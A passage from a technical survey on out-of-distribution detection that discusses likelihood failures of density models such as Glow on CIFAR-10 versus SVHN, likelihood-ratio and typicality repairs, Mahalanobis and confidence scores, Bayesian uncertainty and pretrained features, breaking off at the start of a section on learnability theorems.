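Stored pixel values are whole numbers, so recoding them does not change the probability of a particular image. Le Lan and Dinh accept that their proof does not apply directly to such data, but users must still make a similar choice about which inputs count as the same. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, imagine a dataset of 1,000 dog breeds and 10 cat breeds. If it holds as many dogs as cats, a model that learns the frequency of each breed will give a typical dog breed a hundredth of the probability of a typical cat breed. A probability threshold would reject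 dogs long before cats, although the user may only want to detect other animals. Grouping the animals by species removes this difference, but the user has to know that species is the right level.

### House numbers more likely than the training photographs

These worries were theoretical until density models became good enough to test on real images. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow on CIFAR-10. Glow is a normalizing flow, an invertible network that maps images to Gaussian noise. The model can compute an image's density exactly by multiplying the density of its noise by a factor for how much the network stretches space around that image.

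"Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?" reports likelihoods in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of values in the image, so lower numbers mean more likely images. For a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, new CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.464, and images of house numbers from SVHN averaged 2.389. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the gap is about 3,300 bits per image, and a typical house-number image has a density around 2^3,300 times that of a typical CIFAR-10 photograph. A detector that rejects low densities would reject the photographs first. The same happened with a Glow trained on pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST), which averaged 2.958 on new clothing pictures and 1.833 on handwritten digits.

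Nalisnick and colleagues ruled out several easy explanations. The effect also appeared in two other kinds of density model, PixelCNN and the variational autoencoder. Averaging five separately trained Glows made almost no difference, and stopping training early would not have helped, because SVHN had the higher likelihood throughout training. However, a Glow trained on SVHN did not assign higher likelihood to CIFAR-10.

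Nalisnick and colleagues attributed this to the spread of pixel values. The two datasets have similar average images, but SVHN's house numbers vary less around that average. Summed over pixel positions, the variances in the three colour channels are 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6 for SVHN and 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10. They approximated log p(x) by a quadratic around the shared average. For a version of Glow whose stretching factor is the same for every image, the approximation predicts a higher average likelihood for the dataset with less variance, whatever the network's weights. They concluded that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. As predicted, fading images towards grey raised their likelihood, and images of a single colour had the highest likelihood, at 0.589 bits per dimension. The approximation is crude away from the average image, but it fits these observations well.

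Zhang and Wischik reproduce the effect without a neural network. In their example, ID inputs follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and OOD inputs follow one with mean 0 and a much smaller standard deviation, so the outliers cluster where p_in is highest. With an OOD standard deviation of 0.1, a detector that uses the exact density has an AUROC of only 0.063.

### Faulty models or the wrong target

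Zhang and colleagues attribute the result to estimation error, and think it plausible that the supports of CIFAR-10 and SVHN do not overlap. If they do not, the true CIFAR-10 density is zero at every SVHN image, and the trained models are wrong there. The reparameterisation argument then no longer applies either, because reparameterisation cannot move a point from outside the support of p_in into it.

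A model that generates convincing images can still assign higher probability to OOD images than to ID images. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which p_in is uniform over a million images and p_out is uniform over 10,000 others. Suppose a model moves 1% of the probability from the million to the 10,000. Each OOD image then has a probability of one in a million, slightly more than the 0.99 in a million left for each ID image. The model still generates ID images 99% of the time, and its average log-likelihood on them falls by only 0.01. If there are just 100 OOD images, moving 0.01% of the probability is enough.

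The figures for Glow give a rough estimate of how small the error could be in practice. The Glow trained on SVHN needs 2.057 bits per dimension for house numbers, or about 6,320 bits per image. If typical house-number images are about equally probable, there are at most around 2^6,320 of them. The Glow trained on CIFAR-10 assigns each one a probability of about 2^−7,340, so it assigns all of them together only about 2^−1,020 and will never generate one. For the same reason, we could not tell from any training set whether the true probability of a house number under p_in is 2^−1,020 or zero. Zhang and colleagues themselves call the assumption of separate supports untestable.

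Kirichenko and colleagues (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, found that flows mostly learn correlations between neighbouring pixels, along with general-purpose transformations that are not specific to the training images. House numbers have such correlations too. When they changed the flow's layers, it learned more about what the images depict. They also trained a flow directly to lower the density of OOD images, which improved detection. Zhang and colleagues did the same with a PixelCNN and found that the likelihood of ID images could stay high. The architectures can therefore represent a model that rejects house numbers. But if the ordinary and corrected models fit the ID data about equally well, those data provide little basis for choosing the corrected one, which these experiments obtained by training on OOD images too.

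When the distributions do overlap, even a perfect model of p_in can detect outliers less well than a flawed one. Zhang and colleagues showed this by treating an already trained Glow as the true p_in, so that they knew its density exactly. They drew 40,000 images from it and briefly trained another Glow on them. The copy modeled ID images worse than the original, at 3.67 bits per dimension against 3.45. Yet with photographs of celebrity faces as OOD data, the copy had an AUROC of 0.98 and the true density 0.96. Zhang and colleagues take this odd result as a reason to doubt that real image datasets overlap. But the result is consistent with overlap, because the best score is p_in/p_out, and a poor estimate of p_in can rank inputs more like that ratio than p_in itself does.

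Li and colleagues show this in one dimension. ID inputs follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, written N(0, 1), and outliers follow N(2, 1). The developer's model is N(μ, 1). The correct model has μ = 0, but detection is best as μ goes to minus infinity. In that limit, the model's fit to the ID data becomes infinitely bad, but the smaller of any two inputs gets the higher density. The likelihood ratio, here exp(2 − 2x), ranks inputs in the same order.

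With the correct model, an ID input X scores higher than an outlier Y when |X| < |Y|, which happens when Y − X and Y + X have the same sign. These two quantities are independent Gaussians, each with mean 2 and variance 2, so each is positive with probability 0.921. The AUROC is therefore 0.921² + 0.079² = 0.855. With μ at minus infinity, X scores higher whenever X < Y, so the AUROC is 0.921.

| Model | Outliers from N(2, 1) | Outliers from N(−2, 1) |
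|---|---|---|
| μ = 0, the true density | 0.855 | 0.855 |
| μ → −∞ | 0.921 | 0.079 |

The absurd model has the higher AUROC because it includes an assumption about p_out, that outliers lie to the right. This assumption raises AUROC by 0.066 if it is true and lowers it by 0.776 if outliers lie to the left. The true density is a reasonable choice for someone who doesn't know which side the outliers are on, but using it still assumes that they lie away from the centre.

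Li and colleagues argue that a detector should estimate the probability that x is OOD, and they write this probability as p(x | OOD)/p(x) times a constant. This is right if p(x) is the density of deployment inputs, a mixture of p_in and p_out. If p(x) is instead the density that a model learns from ID data, the ratio ranks inputs correctly but is not proportional to the probability. In the Gaussian example, the ratio is 54.6 at x = 3 and 403 at x = 4, while the probabilities are 0.982 and 0.998 if half of the inputs are outliers.

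They also looked for the conflict between fit and detection in trained models:

- **Gaussian mixtures.** They took the features that a network called ResNet-50 computes for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and fitted one Gaussian to each class, as the Mahalanobis detector does. They then replaced the fitted covariance step by step with the identity matrix, which ignores the shape of the data. The fit to ID data got worse, and detection of photographs from other classes improved at every step.
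- **Normalizing flows.** They trained flows of various sizes on celebrity faces and used CIFAR-10 as OOD data. The flows with the worst fit were poor detectors, but beyond some point a better fit lowered the AUROC.
- **Diffusion models.** These models generate images by removing noise in many small steps, and their training loss approximates a bound on the likelihood. Li and colleagues used the loss of a Diffusion Transformer trained on ImageNet as a score. It did fairly well against photographs of plants and animals from the iNaturalist collection but failed badly against photographs of textures. The model could often restore a noisy texture accurately even though it had never trained on the texture dataset.

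These experiments show that a developer cannot choose a detector by its likelihood on held-out ID data. They do not show how much of the failure would remain with a perfect density, because every model in them is an imperfect estimate. Only the constructed examples, where p_in is known exactly, can separate errors in estimating the density from failures of the density itself, and they show that a perfect density can fail. How often it would fail on real photographs is unknown.

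### Every score has a blind spot

Zhang and colleagues prove that no single function of the input, whether the density or any other, works against every p_out. Let φ be any function that turns an input into a number, even one computed from the exact p_in. As long as φ(x) does not determine x, there is a distribution Q, different from p_in, under which φ(x) has the same distribution as it does under p_in. Any threshold on φ then rejects OOD inputs from Q as often as it rejects ID inputs, so the detection rate equals the false-alarm rate and the AUROC is 0.5.

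To construct Q, we group the inputs by their value of φ and redistribute probability within each group, keeping each group's total probability the same as under p_in. The detector's output depends only on which group an input belongs to, so the detector cannot distinguish Q from p_in.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a two-dimensional standard Gaussian as p_in and its log-density as φ. The density depends only on the distance from the origin, so the groups are circles. Sliding each point drawn from p_in around its circle to the diagonal line x₁ = x₂ produces a new distribution. Its points have the same distribution of densities under p_in as the originals, so a density threshold is no better than guessing. A detector that rejected points on the diagonal would make almost no errors, so the failure comes from using density as the score.

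The theorem rules out a detector that works for every outlier distribution, but a particular product may never receive inputs from the distribution its detector misses. The condition on φ also matters, because if inputs are single numbers and φ(x) = x, every change in the input distribution changes the distribution of φ. Even then, a threshold that rejects only small values misses outliers that are too large.

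*Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jaziri, Rogmann et al., 2026) extends the result to several distributions. Under the same condition, there are two OOD distributions that differ from each other and from p_in, yet φ has the same distribution under all three. A single score may therefore be unable to distinguish one kind of outlier from another. Jaziri and colleagues found something similar in practice. Detectors trained on CIFAR-10 separated ID images well from many kinds of OOD images, but the scores of the different kinds overlapped heavily, and inferring the kind of shift from the scores was much less accurate. This matters if a system should discard corrupted images but save images of new classes for retraining.

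Their alternative, DISC, uses a diffusion model and records several measures of similarity at different stages of denoising instead of a single number, because some shifts change the structure of an image and others change its finer appearance. They report that it matches or beats leading detectors and can also identify the type of shift. Other recent diffusion-based detectors score how well a model fills in missing parts of an image, or compare features before and after denoising. Using many numbers makes the groups of indistinguishable inputs smaller, but the same proof applies to a list of numbers. Blind spots remain unless the list uniquely identifies the input, and someone still has to decide which combinations of values to reject.

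### Repairs as choices of p_out

Most repairs keep the density model but divide its output by a second quantity. Zhang and Wischik interpret this divisor as a stand-in for p_out, the density of outliers, so a developer can judge a repair by whether its stand-in resembles the outliers that the detector will encounter.

Ren and colleagues proposed a repair of this kind in 2019, after observing that the background of an image can dominate its likelihood. Zhang and Wischik describe the method as assuming that background and content are independent, so that p(x) is the product of a background term and a content term. The developer trains a second density model on copies of the training images, perturbed in a way that should destroy their content but preserve their background. The two models' background terms are then roughly equal and cancel in the ratio of their likelihoods, leaving a comparison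 of content. The method therefore implicitly treats images with familiar backgrounds and scrambled content as outliers. Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models*, found that methods trained on perturbed inputs fail for certain OOD datasets, as one would expect when real outliers differ from the training data in some other way.

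Serrà and colleagues needed no extra model for their repair. They observed that complex images tend to have low likelihoods, and corrected for this with a general-purpose compression program. If L(x) is the length in bits of the compressed image, their score is

S(x) = log₂ p_in(x) + L(x).

This score is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio in which p_out(x) is proportional to 2^(−L(x)), so images that compress easily have a higher probability under p_out. Suppose, with invented figures, that a photograph has a log₂-likelihood of −10,000 and compresses to 15,000 bits, while a house number has −7,000 and compresses to 9,000. The density ranks the house number higher, but the score ranks the photograph higher, at 5,000 to 2,000. The score measures how much better the trained model encodes an image than the general compression program does. That improvement might be almost as large for an unfamiliar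 animal photographed by the same camera as for a familiar one, so this p_out may work better for detecting simple outliers than new classes.

Zhang and Wischik also discuss a 2021 proposal to divide the full model's density by that of a model limited to small patches of an image. This fits the finding that flows learn mostly local correlations, because those correlations cancel in the ratio. The method treats images as outliers when they share local detail with the training images but differ in larger structure. It would be poor at detecting a faulty sensor that changes only the local detail.

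#### Typicality

Typicality tests reject inputs whose likelihood is either unusually high or unusually low. The reason comes from high-dimensional geometry. Almost all samples from a standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions lie about 55 (the square root of 3,072) from the origin, even though the density is highest at the origin. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2020) offers this mismatch as a possible explanation for outliers with high likelihoods.

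Nalisnick and others had already turned the idea into a detector in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019). Let H be the average of −log p_in(x) over ID data. For a single input, the test measures the distance

a(x) = |−log p_in(x) − H|

and rejects x if the distance is large. A house number with a suspiciously high likelihood then counts as an outlier. The test succeeded on many of the difficult pairs of datasets, but for the same pair its performance varied drastically from one density model to another.

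We can derive the p_out implied by this test from its score, a(x). Ranking by typicality is optimal if p_out(x) is proportional to p_in(x) exp(a(x)). This product is constant where p_in is below exp(−H) and proportional to p_in(x)² where p_in is above exp(−H). A typicality test therefore suits outliers that are spread evenly over the low-density region and concentrated around the peaks of p_in. This assumption is broader than Bishop's constant p_out, but it still depends on the coordinates because p_in does.

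Zhang and colleagues object that there is no special reason to treat the typical set as the set of ID inputs. In 100 independent draws that each produce a one with probability 0.75, typical sequences have about 75 ones. The sequence of 100 ones is therefore not typical, although it is about 850 billion times as probable as any particular sequence with 75. Replacing one typical sequence in the set with the sequence of all ones keeps the set the same size and raises its total probability. So small size and high probability cannot justify preferring the typical set.

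Li and colleagues add that whether a point looks typical depends on the feature one measures. In a high-dimensional standard Gaussian, nearly all samples lie far from the origin, so the origin is very atypical in distance. It is typical in the average of its coordinates, which is close to 0 for nearly all samples. The point with every coordinate equal to 1 is at exactly the typical distance from the origin, but its average is very unusual.

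Zhang and colleagues explain the successes of typicality tests differently. If trained models mistakenly give some outliers too much density, an unusually high likelihood is a sign of that mistake, and testing for it will help detect those outliers. This would also explain why results vary so much between models, since different models make different errors.

#### Is the ratio a principled score?

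Many of these methods were first devised to fix the CIFAR-10 and SVHN result, which their inventors often describe as a failure of density models. Zhang and Wischik disagree. In their view, the ratio is the general case and the plain density only a special case of it, so dividing by another distribution is "not a hack". They would even define the meaningful content of the training data as the features that p_in has and the stand-in for p_out lacks.

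Zhang and Wischik are right that the score should be a likelihood ratio, but any positive score s(x) is a likelihood ratio for p_out proportional to p_in(x)/s(x), provided that this quantity has a finite total. Good and bad detectors can both be written this way, so the case for a detector has to rest on its p_out. Zhang and Wischik leave open how to find a p_out that works against many kinds of outlier. They also apply this reasoning to detectors that never model p_in. If a classifier's score is the entropy of its class probabilities, which is high when the classifier is unsure, the implied p_out is p_in reweighted towards inputs on which it is unsure. They know of no work on what such a distribution would look like.

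## Classifier features and confidence as substitutes for domain membership

A trained classifier turns every input into features and class probabilities, and many detectors reuse these instead of fitting a density to pixels. This relies on the assumption that whatever separates the known classes from one another also separates them from unknown classes. The assumption is plausible for a classifier with many classes. A network that distinguishes 1,000 kinds of object has to compute features that respond to fur, wheels, leaves and so on, and an unfamiliar object will often produce an unusual combination of them. But training rewards only features that help tell the known classes apart. Li and colleagues imagine a classifier trained on cars and trucks that receives a picture of a dog. Its training did not require it to learn what makes a dog different from both. If the dog shares the features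 that distinguish trucks from cars, the network may confidently label it a truck.

### Distance from the known classes

The best-known feature score is the Mahalanobis distance, which Lee and colleagues applied to neural networks in 2018. Let z be the features that the network computes for input x in the layer before its output, μ_c the average features of training inputs in class c, and Σ the covariance matrix of features around their class averages, pooled over all classes. The score is

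s(x) = −min_c (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c).

The matrix Σ⁻¹ scales the distance from the class average in each direction by how much ID features vary in that direction. Suppose their variance is 4 in one direction and 0.25 in another. An input 4 units from the nearest class average in the first direction has a squared distance of 16/4 = 4, while an input 2 units away in the second has 4/0.25 = 16. The second input looks more out-of-distribution because ID features are rarely that far from the average in that direction.

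The score approximates the log-density of a model in which the features of every class follow a Gaussian with covariance Σ. Morteza and Li (2021), in *Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-distribution Detection*, make this exact by summing over the classes instead of taking the nearest:

GEM(x) = log Σ_c exp(−½ (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)).

(The first Σ is a sum.) If the classes are equally common and their features are Gaussian, GEM equals log p_in in feature space plus a constant.

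Morteza and Li also prove a guarantee for GEM when ID features follow this mixture and OOD features follow one more Gaussian with the same covariance. They bound the average of exp(GEM) over OOD inputs, and the bound falls to zero as the OOD mean moves away from every class mean. The threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs does not depend on the OOD mean, so by Markov's inequality the share of OOD inputs above it (FPR@95) also falls to zero.

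The outliers' distance from the ID classes depends on p_out, and the distance needed to separate them from ID inputs grows with the number of classes. Morteza and Li give a formula for the case where the class means are orthogonal and equally far from the OOD mean. At a distance of 4 standard deviations, it implies that the average of exp(GEM) over outliers is 18% of the ID average with ten classes, but 177% with a hundred. An outlier in the middle gets a small contribution from every class, and a hundred of these add up to more than the large contribution an ID input gets from its own class.

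GEM is also not the best score in this setting. Morteza and Li define the ideal detector as a threshold on p_in, which ignores the denominator of the likelihood ratio. With one class and one feature, their setting includes the earlier example of N(0, 1) against N(2, 1), where the ratio did better than the exact density. The ratio's advantage disappears as the outliers move further away.

On real networks, the exact sum made almost no difference. With CIFAR-100 as ID data, GEM and the Mahalanobis score both had an average FPR@95 of 57.0% over six OOD sets, compared with 73.6% for the energy score and 80.4% for the maximum softmax probability. With CIFAR-10 as ID data, GEM's average FPR@95 was 37.2%, slightly worse than the energy score's.

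Real features also depart from the Gaussian assumption. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) reports that the lengths of feature vectors vary strongly within and between classes in ways the fitted Gaussians do not reproduce, which makes detection worse. It corrects for this by rescaling all feature vectors to the same length before fitting. Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, instead divide each vector by a power of its length. They choose the power from measurements of ID features alone, which typically works better than using a fixed power. ID data can therefore help tune a distance, at least for the outliers in their tests. But they also found that the performance of Mahalanobis detection varies widely with the data and methods used to train the network.

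### Missing features and irrelevant features

Li and colleagues show how the underlying assumption fails, using a network trained only on the airplanes, cats and trucks in CIFAR-10. The network classified these three classes with 95% accuracy, but the Mahalanobis score detected dogs as OOD with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. A network can separate cats from airplanes and trucks without learning features that separate cats from dogs, and the dogs almost entirely overlap the cats in a two-dimensional projection of this network's features.

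AUROC may be low because the features contain no difference between ID and OOD inputs, or because they contain a difference that the distance doesn't capture. To tell these apart, Li and colleagues trained what they call an oracle, a linear classifier that learns from labeled ID and OOD features, and tested it on held-out features of both kinds. The oracle has the labels for d that an ordinary detector lacks, so its AUROC indicates how much information about the domain the features contain.

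They applied this to four networks trained on ImageNet, two convolutional ResNets and two vision transformers (ViTs). The OOD data were Textures, iNaturalist and ImageNet-OOD. ImageNet-OOD contains photographs from the larger ImageNet-21K collection that show none of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. On the harder sets, even the oracle could not clearly separate ID from OOD features. Li and colleagues attribute the remaining error, 1 minus the oracle's AUROC, to indistinguishable features and call it irreducible.

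"Irreducible" is too strong, because a linear classifier can miss differences that another detector would find. Suppose a single feature has variance 1 within every class, the two known classes have means of −4 and 4, and the outliers have a mean of 0. No linear score has an AUROC above 0.5, since half of the ID inputs lie on each side of the outliers, but the Mahalanobis score has an AUROC of about 0.99. Linear classifiers are much more powerful with hundreds of features, so the oracle is a reasonable proxy for the best detector, as Li and colleagues also describe it. However, it only estimates how much information is missing from the features.

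They then measured how much irrelevant features hurt the Mahalanobis score's performance. They ran principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation, on ID and OOD features together and kept the first 32, 64, 128 or 256 components, choosing the number that gave the highest AUROC for each OOD set. This raised the Mahalanobis AUROC by more than 10 points on average. For the two ViTs, it removed nearly all of the gap between the Mahalanobis score and the oracle.

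The components chosen for one outlier set did not transfer to others. With one of the ViTs, the 32 components chosen for ImageNet-OOD improved detection of that set but made detection of Textures and iNaturalist much worse. So the network had computed features that could identify each kind of outlier, but the useful features differed between kinds.

A small constructed example reproduces this pattern. Let the ID features be two independent standard Gaussians, z₁ and z₂. In one world the outliers have the same distribution except that z₁ is shifted by 2, and in the other z₂ is shifted by 2. The AUROCs are:

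| Score | Outliers shifted in z₁ | Outliers shifted in z₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance, both features | 0.816 | 0.816 |
| Mahalanobis distance, z₁ only | 0.855 | 0.5 |
| Mahalanobis distance, z₂ only | 0.5 | 0.855 |
| Linear oracle trained on outliers shifted in z₁ | 0.921 | 0.5 |

The ID features are identical in both worlds and symmetric between z₁ and z₂, so they give no reason to drop one feature over the other. Keeping both is the cautious choice, but it hurts detection more as the number of features grows. With 98 more irrelevant features, the Mahalanobis AUROC falls to about 0.58, although the oracle could still reach 0.921. The three-input example was underdetermined in the same way, since one p_in was compatible with two opposite rankings.

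Some methods try to identify irrelevant directions from ID data. Relative Mahalanobis subtracts the distance under a single Gaussian fitted to all classes together, and ViM combines features with logits. Li and colleagues found that on ImageNet-OOD both improved detection with the ResNets, but with the ViTs they made little difference or made it worse. Choosing components using OOD data did better in every case.

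*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) proves a general version of the symmetry in the table. If OOD features have the same covariance as ID features but a different mean, the AUROC of a single-Gaussian Mahalanobis detector depends on the size of the shift, measured relative to Σ, and not on its direction. The paper presents its work as complementary to that of Li and colleagues, but its measurements suggest that the loss is often small. Across 19 settings with images, text and scanned documents, a linear classifier trained with OOD labels had AUROCs from 0.87 to 1.00. It beat the best ID-only detector by 0.001 for CIFAR-10 against house numbers and by 0.02 to 0.10 for most outliers close to the training data. The largest difference was 0.29, for newsgroup posts about Macintosh hardware.

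These gaps are not directly comparable with the oracle experiments on ImageNet. Balachandran's classifier used a 77-number summary of how a network responds when parts of it are switched off, whereas some of the competing detectors used the network's features directly. The work is also a preprint by one independent researcher. Still, it usefully corrects the idea that ID-only detectors must perform badly. The direction a detector emphasizes matters little when an outlier is far from the ID data in most directions.

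Balachandran also offers a reason why ignoring Σ can help, as it did when Li and colleagues replaced the fitted covariance with the identity matrix. In four settings, most of the difference between ID and OOD inputs lay in directions where ID inputs varied a lot, and Σ⁻¹ gives those directions little weight. Moving Σ towards the identity improved detection in most settings, but the fitted Σ was slightly better in a minority.

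### Uncertainty about the label

Detectors based on logits inherit the problem of missing features, because a network computes its logits from its features. They can also mistake ambiguous in-distribution inputs for OOD ones, because low confidence means that the classifier is unsure which known class to choose. For a photograph of a desk with a keyboard on it, a classifier might reasonably assign a probability of 0.5 to each of the two classes, even if the photograph's domain posterior is 1.

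Many ImageNet photographs have several valid labels. Li and colleagues identified these images using human annotations and found that classifiers had much lower confidence on them than on other ID images. Confidence-based scores separated them from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6. In a product that processes many cluttered scenes, many of a confidence threshold's false alarms would therefore be on ordinary inputs.

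The opposite error, high confidence on an OOD input, is more dangerous. Li and colleagues trained a small network to distinguish cars from trucks and then gave it pictures of dogs. It classified the dogs as trucks, with almost the same distribution of confidence as for real trucks, so no confidence threshold could separate the two. Larger networks trained on ImageNet gave images of striped textures confidence scores so similar to those of ID photographs that detection was close to chance.

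The maximum softmax probability had an average FPR@95 of 66.5% over 14 networks and the three OOD sets. The averages for the largest logit, the energy score and the entropy of the class probabilities were also above 60%. A random score would have an FPR@95 of 95%, so confidence carries information about the domain, but a system using it with a 5% false-alarm rate would still accept most of these outliers.

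The results on language were worse. Li and colleagues tested a BART language model trained on Multi-NLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Its ID accuracy was 96.3%. On SNLI, a set of sentence pairs drawn from image captions, the four confidence scores had FPR@95 values of 95.0% to 95.7%, no better than a random score. On QNLI, which is adapted from questions about Wikipedia, the values range from 82.6% to 88.4% in their results table, although their text gives a higher figure.

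However, the SNLI result is not clearly a failure of the classifier. SNLI sentence pairs have the same three labels as those in Multi-NLI, so a confident answer may also be correct. Li and colleagues make a related point about covariate shift in general. Engineers design networks and training procedures to keep predictions the same when an image is shifted or noisy, and the better they succeed, the less useful those predictions are for detecting such changes.

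Combining features with confidence does not reliably solve either problem. Li and colleagues added a normalized Mahalanobis score to a normalized maximum softmax probability. The sum did better than either score alone on Textures for some networks, but had no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD. If a dog has the same features as a cat, it also has the same logits, so combining the two scores will not distinguish them.

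### Uncertainty about the model

Bayesian methods offer a more promising kind of uncertainty. Instead of one set of parameters, they keep a probability distribution over parameters θ that are compatible with the training data. The entropy H of the averaged prediction then splits into two parts:

H(E_θ[p(y | x, θ)]) = E_θ[H(p(y | x, θ))] + I(y; θ).

The first term on the right, aleatoric uncertainty, is the average uncertainty of the individual models. The second, epistemic uncertainty, is the mutual information between label and parameters, which measures how much the models' predictions differ. If two equally probable models each give cat and dog a probability of 0.5, the total is 1 bit and all of it is aleatoric. If one gives cat 0.99 and the other gives dog 0.99, the total is still 1 bit, but 0.92 bits are epistemic. Using epistemic uncertainty avoids the problem with the desk and the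 keyboard, because the models' predictions can match even when a photograph is ambiguous.

Disagreement between models is meant to reveal OOD inputs because models should agree near the training data, which constrain them, and disagree elsewhere. Li and colleagues object that epistemic uncertainty shrinks as training data accumulate. With unlimited ID data, the distribution over parameters collapses to a single setting, so the disagreement is zero for every input. The domain posterior does not shrink to zero with more data, because collecting more training photographs does not change how many outliers a deployed system will meet, so the two quantities cannot be the same.

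They illustrate this with a linear classifier for airplanes, dogs and trucks, built on features from an ImageNet network. They estimate epistemic uncertainty with a Laplace approximation, which replaces the distribution over parameters with a Gaussian centred on the best fit. As they added training data, the Gaussian narrowed and OOD detection got worse, approaching the performance of a single non-Bayesian classifier.

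But this experiment was bound to show a collapse, because a linear classifier has a fixed number of parameters, and enough ID data will determine all of them and therefore how the classifier extrapolates. A Bayesian can reply that a prior over functions would be better than one over a few parameters, and that it can encode distance from the data.

For example, suppose a prior gives an unknown function f variance 1 everywhere and a correlation of exp(−|x − x′|) between its values at x and x′. Suppose also that all training inputs lie between 0 and 1, and that there are enough of them to determine f exactly on that interval. The remaining variance at x = 1 + δ, for δ > 0, is then 1 − exp(−2δ), which is 0.18 at x = 1.1 and 0.86 at x = 2. More data between 0 and 1 will not reduce it. So the general claim that epistemic uncertainty must vanish outside the support of p_in is wrong for models of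 this kind.

The reply still does not make the domain posterior identifiable. With several features, the prior also has to specify how quickly f can change in each direction. If every training photograph was taken in daylight, they contain no evidence about how quickly f changes as the light fades, so the prior determines whether a dusk photograph counts as near or far. Inside the support, epistemic uncertainty still shrinks to zero, even where outliers are common, so a frozen camera that keeps sending a familiar street scene would produce inputs with very low uncertainty.

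### Larger networks and more pretraining

Large networks trained on diverse data can still miss outliers, even though they compute many features. Li and colleagues tested twelve networks of increasing size, up to ViT-G/14 DINOv2, a vision transformer pretrained without labels on an internet-scale image collection. On ImageNet-OOD, the error they attribute to indistinguishable features fell very slowly with scale and was still above 5% for the largest network. The best of six ordinary scores also performed well below the oracle. Using OOD data to select components recovered much of the difference, so choosing the relevant directions was still a problem in larger networks.

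Pretraining data can matter more than network size. Li and colleagues compared 54 networks and found that detection generally improved with ImageNet accuracy, but that networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K detected ImageNet-OOD images much better than others of similar accuracy. ImageNet-OOD consists of images from ImageNet-21K, so these networks had already trained on the outliers. Their pretraining didn't include labels for d, but it encouraged features that distinguish the "unknown" classes from the known ones.

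*Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that DINOv2 is a strong OOD detector without fine-tuning, and that fine-tuning it on ImageNet lowered its performance on three of four OOD sets. This drop would be expected if training on the known classes weakens features that those classes do not need.

Newer networks have improved the results considerably. Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, froze pretrained networks and fitted two detectors to unlabelled ID features. One used the Mahalanobis distance to a single Gaussian, and the other used a small diffusion model to measure how typical a feature vector is of its neighbourhood. With features from DINOv3, DINOv2's successor, the diffusion detector reached an AUROC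 of 94.3% on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, a pair that is usually hard to separate because the classes are similar. That is close to the results of networks fine-tuned with labels. With larger networks, both detectors improved and the difference between them almost disappeared, in language as well as vision.

These results are the best argument for feature-based detection and weaken any claim that it is useless in practice. The detectors are fitted to ID data alone, but the features come from a far larger image collection that probably includes many objects like those in the OOD set. Barkley and colleagues also chose the diffusion model's noise level by testing it on house numbers against celebrity faces, although they report that a broad range of levels works about equally well.

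*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, September 2026) introduced a harder test, made of 655 photographs from ImageNet's validation set that are mislabeled and show none of its 1,000 classes. One is a Denison barb, a small fish, that ImageNet labels an electric ray. The paper tested eight networks, each with 21 detectors. The best combination, a linear classifier on frozen DINOv3 features with a relative version of the *Mahalanobis++* score, had an FPR@95 of 64.4%. The best detector for ResNet-50, an older network trained only on ImageNet, had an FPR@95 of 80.2%.

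More than half of these photographs show something closely related to the class on their label, such as another breed or a species of the same genus, so the features have to capture fine distinctions. The photographs also went through the same collection process as the rest of ImageNet, which removes any difference in style that a detector could use. If ID means drawn from the distribution that produced the training data, they are ID. The training set probably contains similar photographs with similar wrong labels, and even a perfect estimate of the domain posterior would give no reason to reject them. Rozumnyi and colleagues count them as OOD because their classes are not on the list, which is a judgement about what the labels are supposed to mean.

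## Which assumptions make detection learnable: the theorems

A detector that scores features works when outliers lie away from the known classes, and developers usually check whether they do by testing on particular datasets. Learning theorists instead specify exactly which pairs of p_in and p_out they assume can occur, then ask whether some learner (an algorithm that turns ID samples into a detector) can succeed on all of them.

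Their standard of success comes from probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, the main mathematical theory of supervised learning. A learner chooses a rule from a fixed class, and the rule's risk is its expected loss on new inputs. The class is learnable if some learner, given enough examples, will very probably choose a rule whose risk is close to the lowest in the class, whatever distribution the examples come from. For rules with two possible answers, this holds exactly when the class has a finite VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that its rules can split into two groups in every possible way. For example, the class of rules that each accept every number except one has VC dimension 1, because no rule in it can reject two numbers.

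Fang and colleagues adapt this definition to detection. They use the term domain for a combination of an ID distribution, an OOD distribution and an outlier share π, and the term domain space for the set of domains that the learner has to cope with. If every error costs 1 and we ignore class labels, a detector h has risk

R(h) = (1 − π) R_in(h) + π R_out(h),

where R_in(h) is its false-alarm rate and R_out(h) is the share of OOD inputs it accepts. Detection is learnable in a domain space if some learner's expected risk approaches the lowest risk in the class as the sample grows, at a rate that holds for every domain in the space. The learner can exploit knowledge of the domain space, but all its samples come from p_in.

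### When the distributions overlap

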